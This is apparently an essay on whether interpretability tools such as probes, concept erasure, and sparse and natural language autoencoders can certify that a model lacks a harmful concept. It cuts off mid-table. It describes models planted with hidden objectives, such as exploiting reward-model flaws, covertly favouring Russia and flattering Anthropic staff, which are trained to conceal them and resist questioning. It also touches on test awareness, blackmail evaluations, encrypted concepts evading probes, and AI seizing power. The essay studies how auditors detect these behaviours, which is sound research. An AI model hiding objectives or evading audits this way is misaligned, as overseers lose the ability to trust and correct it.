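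One part of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average prediction over a group of texts equals its prediction for the group's average activation. The theorem covers convex losses, for which the penalty on an average prediction is never more than the average of the penalties. Replacing every activation with its group's average therefore never raises the probe's loss. If all the groups have the same average, the probe then makes the same prediction for every text, so it can't do better than the best constant guess. For the converse, if the averages differ, a linear probe can achieve lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

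The theorem also leads to a method for erasing a concept, called LEACE. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. LEACE changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit of this general kind that prevents linear probes from detecting the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction.

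An activation can still carry information about a concept even if its average is the same whatever the concept's value. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *z* = *x*₁·*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) whether *z* is +1 or −1. A linear probe that predicts *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has an average squared error of 1 + *b*² + *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is smallest when *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are all zero and the prediction doesn't depend on the activation. LEACE would have nothing to remove and would leave these activations unchanged. But a probe that multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ recovers *z* perfectly. The model's next layer could also do this with two ordinary neurons, because *z* = max(0, *x*₁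 + *x*₂) + max(0, −*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 1.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's colour is the product of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, so a linear probe has trouble detecting it even if the model tracks both. An auditor who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model had no reliable record of the board.

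*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, even for linear probes, the theorem's guarantee covers average loss but not how well a probe's scores rank the texts. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 when a concept is absent. When the concept is present, the number is +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. The average is 0 in both cases, so the theorem applies. But if half the texts have the concept, the rule "present if the number is above 0.5" is right 95% of the time.

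The choice of texts to average also matters. Among activations with *x*₂ = +1, *z* equals *x*₁, and a linear probe reads it without error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a concept across all inputs from erasing it within each class of a task. If *x*₂ separated coding prompts from chemistry prompts, an auditor who pooled the two sets would find equal averages and miss a concept that a linear probe could easily read in either set alone.

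### Whether the model uses the information

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, an example in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), but nothing in the tree consults them. To find out whether a model consults the information a probe has found, researchers change it and watch the output:

1. Find the information with a probe or another decoder.
2. Erase it from the activations, or replace it with the opposite value, and disturb everything else as little as possible.
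3. Let the model finish its computation from the altered activations.
4. Compare the change in output with the effect of an unrelated edit of the same size.

After "People", a model will probably predict "are". If an edit changes the plural to a singular, "is" should become more likely. If the probability of "was" jumps instead, that would suggest the edit damaged something about tense.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several models. Meta's LLaMA 7B became much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech. But the size of the effect depends on the erasure method. A cruder method raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by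 its overall frequency. Belrose and colleagues conclude that this method would have overestimated how much the model needs the concept.

A model can also use a concept most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance most at layer 11, although linear probes decoded it best at earlier layers.

An edit that does not change the model's behavior is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the concept or may use a version that the eraser left in place, as LEACE would leave *z* in the example above. A claim that a model does not use a concept is therefore also relative to a class of decoders.

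### Mistakes and other contexts

Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image left to right will reach to the left for an object on the right. Baker and colleagues use this case to show that information alone cannot explain such mistakes, because the wearer's visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did before. To explain the mistake, we have to say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is.

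Harding applies the same idea to language models. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can edit the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was probably right.

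Some researchers don't think a definition needs the condition that a representation can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The condition is useful to an auditor mainly because it suggests an experiment. A probe for "this is a test" might be detecting multiple-choice formatting, so the auditor could put real requests into that format. If the model mistakes them for tests, its behaviour should change along with the probe's reading, and correcting the activations should change the behaviour back. If only the reading changes, the probe is detecting the formatting.

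Use across contexts matters because auditors train probes on cases where they know the answer and then apply them to cases where they don't. This works only if the model represents the concept the same way in both. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement uniformity, and they cite weak evidence that models don't meet it for truth. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also require coherence, meaning that a probe should give the same label to a sentence and its paraphrase, and opposite labels to a sentence and its negation. An auditor can check coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a probe that labels both statements true is incoherent.

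### Whether each concept is one feature

Most of these methods assume that models store concepts as directions in the activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to Lee and colleagues, 16 papers had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. Following the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, they distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong version, in which models represent all concepts that way. There is a great deal of evidence for the weak version, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. But Lee and colleagues observe that it is hard to falsify, and that finding one concept as a direction in one model doesn't show that other concepts or other models work the same way.

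If the strong version were true, so that every concept was one direction and every direction had one meaning, a complete list of a model's features would be a complete list of its concepts. An auditor could then certify that a model lacks a concept by checking the list. Olah hopes that a complete set of features might allow claims such as "a model will never lie", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The next section covers how much of the list researchers can recover today.

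Smith argues that the list might not exist. It is unclear what counts as one concept, since "dog" might be a single feature or a bundle of breeds. A larger list can also be a worse description. A model that combines three colours with three shapes needs six features, but a researcher who looks for more will find nine, one for each coloured shape, and miss how the model combines them. Some features may also be intermediate steps in a computation that correspond to nothing in the input or output, like a loop counter in a program. The most serious objection for auditors is that a system can contain knowledge that is not stored anywhere as a separate item. A chess program might follow the rule for moving knights through many small dispositions, none of which represents the rule.

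The clearest experimental evidence against the idea that each concept has a single direction comes from how models represent the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as counting days forward from a weekday. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction is enough. For example, Tuesday and Sunday get the same value along the direction that points to Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes part of this account. It replaces the weekday at the end of a passage with each of the other days, and tests whether activations that lie between two days have moved around the circle or only shifted with the surrounding text. The days take up more than one dimension either way.

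Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples: spirals that represent numbers during addition, and nested layers, like an onion's, that represent a token's position in an older kind of network. Two studies cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that refusal and truthfulness also take up several dimensions, which should concern an auditor more than the weekday example. An auditor who erased a single refusal direction and saw refusals continue might wrongly conclude that the direction had nothing to do with refusing.

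*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a strong form of the hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for language models like today's, but that a direction is still a useful approximation for some concepts. That seems right. A direction that predicts a concept and changes the model's behaviour supports a presence claim even if most concepts work in some other way. But failing to find such a direction justifies an absence claim only if the strong form is true, at least for that concept.

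### Concepts without skills, and skills without concepts

Lee and colleagues list deception among the concepts that researchers have found as directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A model needs that concept to follow the plot of a spy novel or warn someone about a scam, so finding it is no evidence that the model lies. It also doesn't show that the model could lie well. A model might be good at spotting other people's lies but unable to do the planning needed to keep a false story consistent through an hour of questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive just as much as one that aims to be truthful. An auditor who found an excellent internal representation of truth therefore still wouldn't know which kind of model it was.

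The chess program AlphaZero, another of Smith's examples, has skill without a concept. It may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations rated it higher. The program records the choice but may not store the reason anywhere. A language model might likewise be good at manipulating people through many small habits of phrasing, without having a concept of manipulation. If an auditor searched for that concept and found nothing, the result would not be grounds for certifying that the model cannot manipulate anyone.

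In one kind of case, the absence of a concept does rule out a behaviour. A model can adjust its behaviour to whether it is being tested only if its activations carry some information about that. Without that information, it could not fake good behaviour for tests, whatever its other skills. But the information would have to be unavailable to every possible decoder, including the model's own later layers, and failed probes cannot establish that. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, activations could hold a concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe would find but later layers containing the key could still use.

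## The part of the computation that cannot be read

A probe tests for one concept that the auditor thought of in advance. Researchers have also built tools meant to describe everything in an activation, but none of them describes all of it. The opaque part is the part of a model's computation that the auditor's explanation does not account for, so it depends on the tool as well as the model.

The tools in this section can turn their explanation of an activation *x* back into an approximate copy, *x̂*. The difference *x* − *x̂* is the easiest piece of the opaque part to measure, but an explanation can also fail in ways that barely affect this difference. The examples in the table are invented, apart from the weekdays.

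| What goes wrong | Example | Does *x* − *x̂* reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has not found a feature | It has no entry for a toxin that few texts mention | Barely, if the feature is rare |
| The tool has found a feature, but the label is wrong | An entry labelled "chemistry homework" is also active on nerve agents | No, because the copy is equally accurate whatever the label |
| The structure is not a sum of separate features | The days of the week lie on a circle | Only partly, because many separate entries can imitate a circle |
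| The computation spreads over several layers | A concept takes shape partly in layer 20 and partly in layer 30 | No, if the tool reads only layer 20 |

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most numbers in an activation don't stand for just one thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than a layer has numbers by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. The directions interfere with each other slightly, but this causes few problems as long as only a few features are active at a time.

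An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and then rebuilds the input from that form. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The strength of feature *i* and the rebuilt activation are:

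*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *wᵢ*·*x* + *cᵢ*)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *wᵢ* and *cᵢ* determine when the feature is active, *dᵢ* is the direction it adds to the copy, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many activations, of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)|*dᵢ*|.

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate copies of the activations, and the right-hand term penalises using many features or strong ones. Without the penalty on features, the autoencoder could copy activations almost perfectly using directions that nobody can interpret. A larger *λ* gives shorter explanations but worse copies. Templeton and colleagues say it isn't clear how to make this trade-off, so researchers to some extent choose the size of the opaque part.

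Training leaves the features unlabeled. A person or a language model then labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and describing what they have in common. One of Sonnet's features is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them were active.

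### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text instead of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

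The two copies first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would need to keep track of at the point where each snippet ends. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbalizer gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from its text, and the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions.

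That reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

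The descriptions contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which did not appear in the passage. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

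The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions kept improving, so a better reconstruction doesn't imply a more truthful description. These checks also cover only claims about the input text. An auditor is more interested in claims about the model, such as "it suspects that this is a test", which can't be checked against the text. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could also be inferring something that the activation does not contain.

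For a claim of absence, omissions from the description matter more than inventions. A description of fewer than 500 tokens has to omit a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model cannot put it into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger that other tools can detect but the model can't describe. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far.

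### How much is left over

The usual measure of a copy's accuracy is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of |*x* − *x̂*|²) / (average of |*x* − *x̄*|²),

where *x̄* is the average activation. The denominator is the total variance. A tool that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated natural language autoencoders that reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. One for Google's Gemma-3-27B started reinforcement learning at 0.38 and reached 0.71 after a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by roughly the same factor. The sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. These figures come from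 different models and layers, so they don't show which kind of tool is better.

Because variance is a squared quantity, an FVE of 0.7 means that the typical error is still √0.3, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger dictionaries would leave much of the error in place. They would eventually remove all of it if it consisted only of features that the autoencoder had not learned yet. In autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the best linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders are mostly failing to learn some large groups of directions.

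The half that the formula cannot predict may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, its share of the total variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features per token was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this remainder reconstructed it less well than others did the predictable half, and their features were harder to interpret, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, larger dictionaries of the same kind will shrink the opaque part only to a certain point. Information from autoencoders on earlier parts of the model reduced the remainder more than better encoding did, so part of the problem may come from reading the model one place at a time.

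### Why variance is the wrong measure for absence

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, adds the vector *v* when active, and occurs independently of everything else. It contributes *p*(1 − *p*)|*v*|² to the total variance *V*. If it is active on one token in a million, it accounts for only about a millionth of the variance, even when |*v*|² equals *V* and the feature is therefore as large as a typical activation's distance from the average. If it shares the activation with 300 features of equal size, it accounts for about one 300-millionth.

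The table shows how many such features, each active on one token in a million, could be missing entirely without lowering the FVE further.

| FVE | Very large missing features (\|*v*\|² = *V*) | Ordinary missing features (\|*v*\|² = *V*/300) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 300,000 | 90 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1 | 300 |

No tool comes close to the bottom row. A tool that did could still miss the one feature an auditor was looking for.

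FVE is also an average over the texts the researchers chose. If none of those texts involves the dangerous subject, the feature for that subject contributes nothing to the average. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text without conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. About 95% of the text used to train the natural language autoencoders for Claude resembled pretraining data. A feature that matters only when the model is working as an agent could be extremely rare in either collection.

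An auditor concerned about a particular hazard could instead measure FVE on texts about it. This helps, but an ordinary feature active on a tenth of those tokens would still account for only about 0.03% of the variance. The auditor can't do this for hidden triggers without knowing which texts to use.

### The argument from listing every feature

An auditor could ignore the size of the error and check the list of features instead, which is what Olah hopes a complete list would allow. Machine learning normally deals with averages over a set of inputs, but a claim about what a model will never do also covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. A complete list would provide something finite to check. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, discusses this strategy under the name that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses for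 it, "enumerative safety". As an argument for certifying absence, it needs four premises:

1. The list contains every feature the model can use.
2. The labels correctly describe what the features do.
3. The harmful behaviour needs a feature of its own.
4. Features that are harmless separately do not combine into the harmful behaviour.

If all four premises were true, an auditor who found no harmful entry could certify absence for every possible input, including untested ones. No other method discussed so far could do this, so it matters how far each premise holds.

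### Whether the list is complete

Templeton and colleagues measured how many familiar concepts had a feature in their dictionaries. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet a search of the largest dictionary found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The search checked only five features per phrase, so it may have missed a few. An auditor who took a missing feature as proof of a missing concept would have been wrong about up to about 40% of the boroughs.

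Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers checked this with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely did not. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features in the dictionary, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

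The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was around one mention per 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect a dictionary to need about a billion live features, some 80 times as many. Dangerous technical details may well be mentioned less often than London boroughs. The researchers have no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and don't know how they would tell if they had found them all. They think they are probably orders of magnitude short, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

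The other 65% of the largest dictionary's features were "dead", meaning they were never active in the sample. Most are probably failures of training, which the researchers hope to reduce. But a working feature that is active on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of never appearing in 10 million tokens. An auditor who discarded the dead features might therefore discard some of the rare features that matter most.

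Larger dictionaries might not find the rare features either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as allocating dictionary entries to features. If every feature is a single direction, the best allocation gives one entry to each feature in order of frequency, so a dictionary of *N* entries finds *N* features. But some features are curves or surfaces, like the circle that represents the days of the week. An autoencoder can keep reconstructing a circle more accurately by using more entries, each covering a smaller arc, so additional entries may go to a common circle instead of a rare feature.

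In their model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i*^(−(1+*α*)), and the error on a feature with *n* dictionary entries falls as *n*^(−*β*). Total error is smallest when the number of entries for feature *i* is proportional to *i*^(−(1+*α*)/(1+*β*)). If *β* is smaller than *α*, the common features take up most of the dictionary, and the number of features found with *N* entries grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)). With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a curve or surface and all the others were single directions, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

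Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders have this problem. When they trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the error stopped falling early, leaving entries free for other features. If the shapes inside language models are like that, circles and surfaces may not matter much for coverage.

It is also unclear what would make a dictionary "complete", because adding entries makes it more precise but there is no size at which it is finished. The smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, cites the observation that a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every example it was trained on. Smith compares this to a character in a Borges story who gives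 every number its own name and cannot see why that isn't a number system.

Finally, the list would have to cover every layer. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer, and they believe that training spreads many features across several layers because little in the process favors keeping each feature in one. The activation they read is the sum of the outputs of all previous layers, which helps with features that are complete by that point but not with those that later layers have yet to finish.

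Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered a lot in a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder just before the model's midpoint often mentioned reward models. Descriptions from others two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits that resulted from the training, but did not mention reward models. An auditor who had read only the later layer would have found the habits but not the concept that connected them.

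### Whether the labels are right

Nobody can check 12 million labels by hand, so researchers use language models to write and score them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took the Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and randomized models, then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

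A language model scored each label by reading it alongside passages with some tokens marked and judging whether the marks fell where the feature was active. In many settings, labels for the scrambled models scored about as well as labels for the real ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance when the researchers kept a real model's weights but fed it fresh random noise in place of each token, so the test can detect bad labels.

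Features from scrambled models tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while those from real models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word *river*" can be accurate even for a network that has learned nothing, because the feature only reflects the input word. A high average score therefore shows that the labels predict when features are active, but the list may still not describe what the model has learned to do.

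To support a claim that a model lacks a harmful concept or capability, an auditor needs to know how often harmful features get harmless labels. Average label accuracy over the whole dictionary doesn't measure this. If 99.9% of 12 million labels were right, 12,000 would still be wrong, and the error rate for harmful features could be much higher than the average because they may be rarer and more abstract than the rest.

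Labels can also be right in one context and wrong in another. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found several features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The passages where those features were most active suggested narrower meanings, so a label based on those passages would fit them but miss the feature's grammatical role. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which a list of labels leaves out.

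### Whether harm has a feature of its own

The features an auditor would look for under this argument also appear in harmless models. Besides deception, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for biological weapons, scam emails and sudden betrayals. Any model trained on enough news and fiction will probably have similar ones. A rule that withholds the certificate whenever the list contains such a feature would fail every capable model, so its false-alarm rate would be close to 100%.

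A more careful rule would depend on when a feature is active and what it affects. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send money. When the researchers forced the scam-email feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote one. The feature was present in both cases, and only its activation differed. Templeton and colleagues therefore want to know which features have to be active, or stay inactive, for a model to give advice on making weapons. Answering that requires tracing the computation as well as listing its parts.

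Conversely, a model can cause harm without having any harmful feature. Smith's chess example showed that a system can have a skill that it doesn't store as a separate item. Segerie quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need to plan for it, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need to plan for the jungle. Such a model might still seize power when the opportunity came, but an auditor reading its features beforehand would find no plan because the model hadn't formed one yet.

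The harmful content can also come from outside the model. Segerie gives the example of a system that follows whatever a recipe book says. The ability to follow recipes is harmless and useful, and the danger depends on the book.

### Whether harmless features can add up to harm

Segerie compares features to atoms, whose individual properties are a poor guide to how dangerous a molecule will be. For instance, a model's awareness of its situation probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users currently need. Each of these features is harmless, and removing them would make the model worse at its job, but together they might enable it to detect that it is being tested.

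Harmless concepts combine in the same way. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City, so the model could represent the city without a separate feature for it. This is one reason the model could still represent the London boroughs that were missing from the list of features. A dangerous idea could be spread over ordinary features just as easily.

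Checking combinations of features as well as single features is not practical. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs and 300 billion billion triples, and a typical token can have a few hundred features active at once. Most combinations never occur, so an auditor could check only those that do. But the result would cover only the texts where the auditor had observed them, and the argument would lose its main advantage over ordinary testing.

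Segerie considers the whole strategy "doomed from the start", in a post that deliberately states its claims strongly. That seems right if the argument is meant to support certification today, because it needs all four of its premises and none has good support. But incomplete lists can still support claims that a model has a concept or capability.

### Searching for one thing

An auditor certifying something about deception doesn't need to know whether the model has features for unrelated concepts, such as the boroughs of London. Nanda describes checking a model for deception as "a much lower bar than fully auditing a model" in a list of reasons to do interpretability research, which Segerie's post criticises point by point. Nanda thought that looking at random bits of a model might be enough.

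Segerie doesn't see how random bits would help, and predicted that if a company ever discovered a deceptive model, ordinary prompting would probably have played a part. The prediction may still be right about deception, but interpretability tools have become more useful since 2023. Anthropic now uses natural language autoencoders in audits before release. They have helped explain odd behaviour and suggested causes that researchers then confirmed by other means.

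A targeted search assumes only that if the model had this property, the search would probably find it, so the auditor doesn't need a complete list. The auditor can support this assumption with a detection rate, which is the share of known cases that the method finds. But those cases have to be similar to the one that worries the auditor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for evaluation awareness in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they picked 50 tokens of the model's response at random, generated a description for each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. The method flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and every flagged one was a conversation about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

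Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts in only one of the 16 evaluations, which tested whether it would resort to blackmail. In that evaluation, the search flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the written output would have. One cause was sampling, since 50 random tokens miss a passage that makes up 1% of a long response about 60% of the time. Sampling more tokens would fix that, but the researchers find it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Another cause was that the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which the model stated it.

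## How often auditors find what was planted

When a search for a hidden property finds nothing, either the property is absent or the method missed it. Testing the method on ordinary models can't show how often it misses, because nobody knows which hidden properties those models have. Researchers therefore train models with hidden properties they have planted, and give them to auditors who don't know what was planted. The share of planted properties that the auditors find is the method's detection rate.

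### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden objective. The method would find 60 of those and miss 40, and it would find nothing in the other 900. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective therefore falls from 10% to 40/940, or about 4.3%.

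In general, with prior probability *π*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

False alarms weaken a clean result because fewer harmless models get one. If the method in the example also flagged 30% of the harmless models, only 630 of them would pass, and the probability that a passing model had something planted in it would be 40/670, or 6.0%. A method that flagged harmless models as often as planted ones would leave that probability at 10%.

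Repeating the search helps only if a later attempt can find what an earlier one missed. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of finding a hidden objective, two failures would lower the probability that the model has one to 1.7%. But the method might always find some kinds of objective, which make up 60% of cases, and never find the rest. Its detection rate would be the same, but the probability would be 4.3% after the first failure and further failures would not lower it.

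### One hidden objective, many auditors

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which four teams of people investigated the same planted model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, it first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The teams had to work out the single objective behind dozens of odd habits.

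Three of the four teams found the planted objective, and access seems to have made the difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it prompts did not. The training data was especially important because it contained the documents about the Oxford paper. The sparse autoencoder used in the game had also been trained on those documents, so it may have served partly as a way to search them. A real model's training data might contain no such documents for an auditor to find.

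All four teams in the game examined the same model with the same planted property, so three out of four is not a detection rate in the sense used above. It doesn't show how often any of the teams would find a different planted property.

Small changes in how researchers build the audited model can also change which methods work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the original game, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model flaws when the model was asked to write the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it was asked to continue a third-person description of the assistant. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who draws 100 samples has a 70% chance of seeing at least one clue. In the replication, 100 samples with each technique revealed almost nothing after the researchers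 trained the model to resist questioning.

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would have about the same chance of at least one win, so the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling lost some correct answers.

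Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether agents could win without the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. In a typical win, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations across the response. Some descriptions called the chocolate an instance of a known reward-model bias. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with this tool and under 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

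This is an advance for presence claims, because a description that names the objective gives the auditor something specific to check. It helps much less with absence claims, because at a detection rate of 15%, a failed search lowers a 10% prior probability that the objective is present only to 8.6%. The tool's score is also probably somewhat higher because the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

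### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing agents on a wider range of planted properties. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

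Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this step, models trained on chats confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. They report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

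The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
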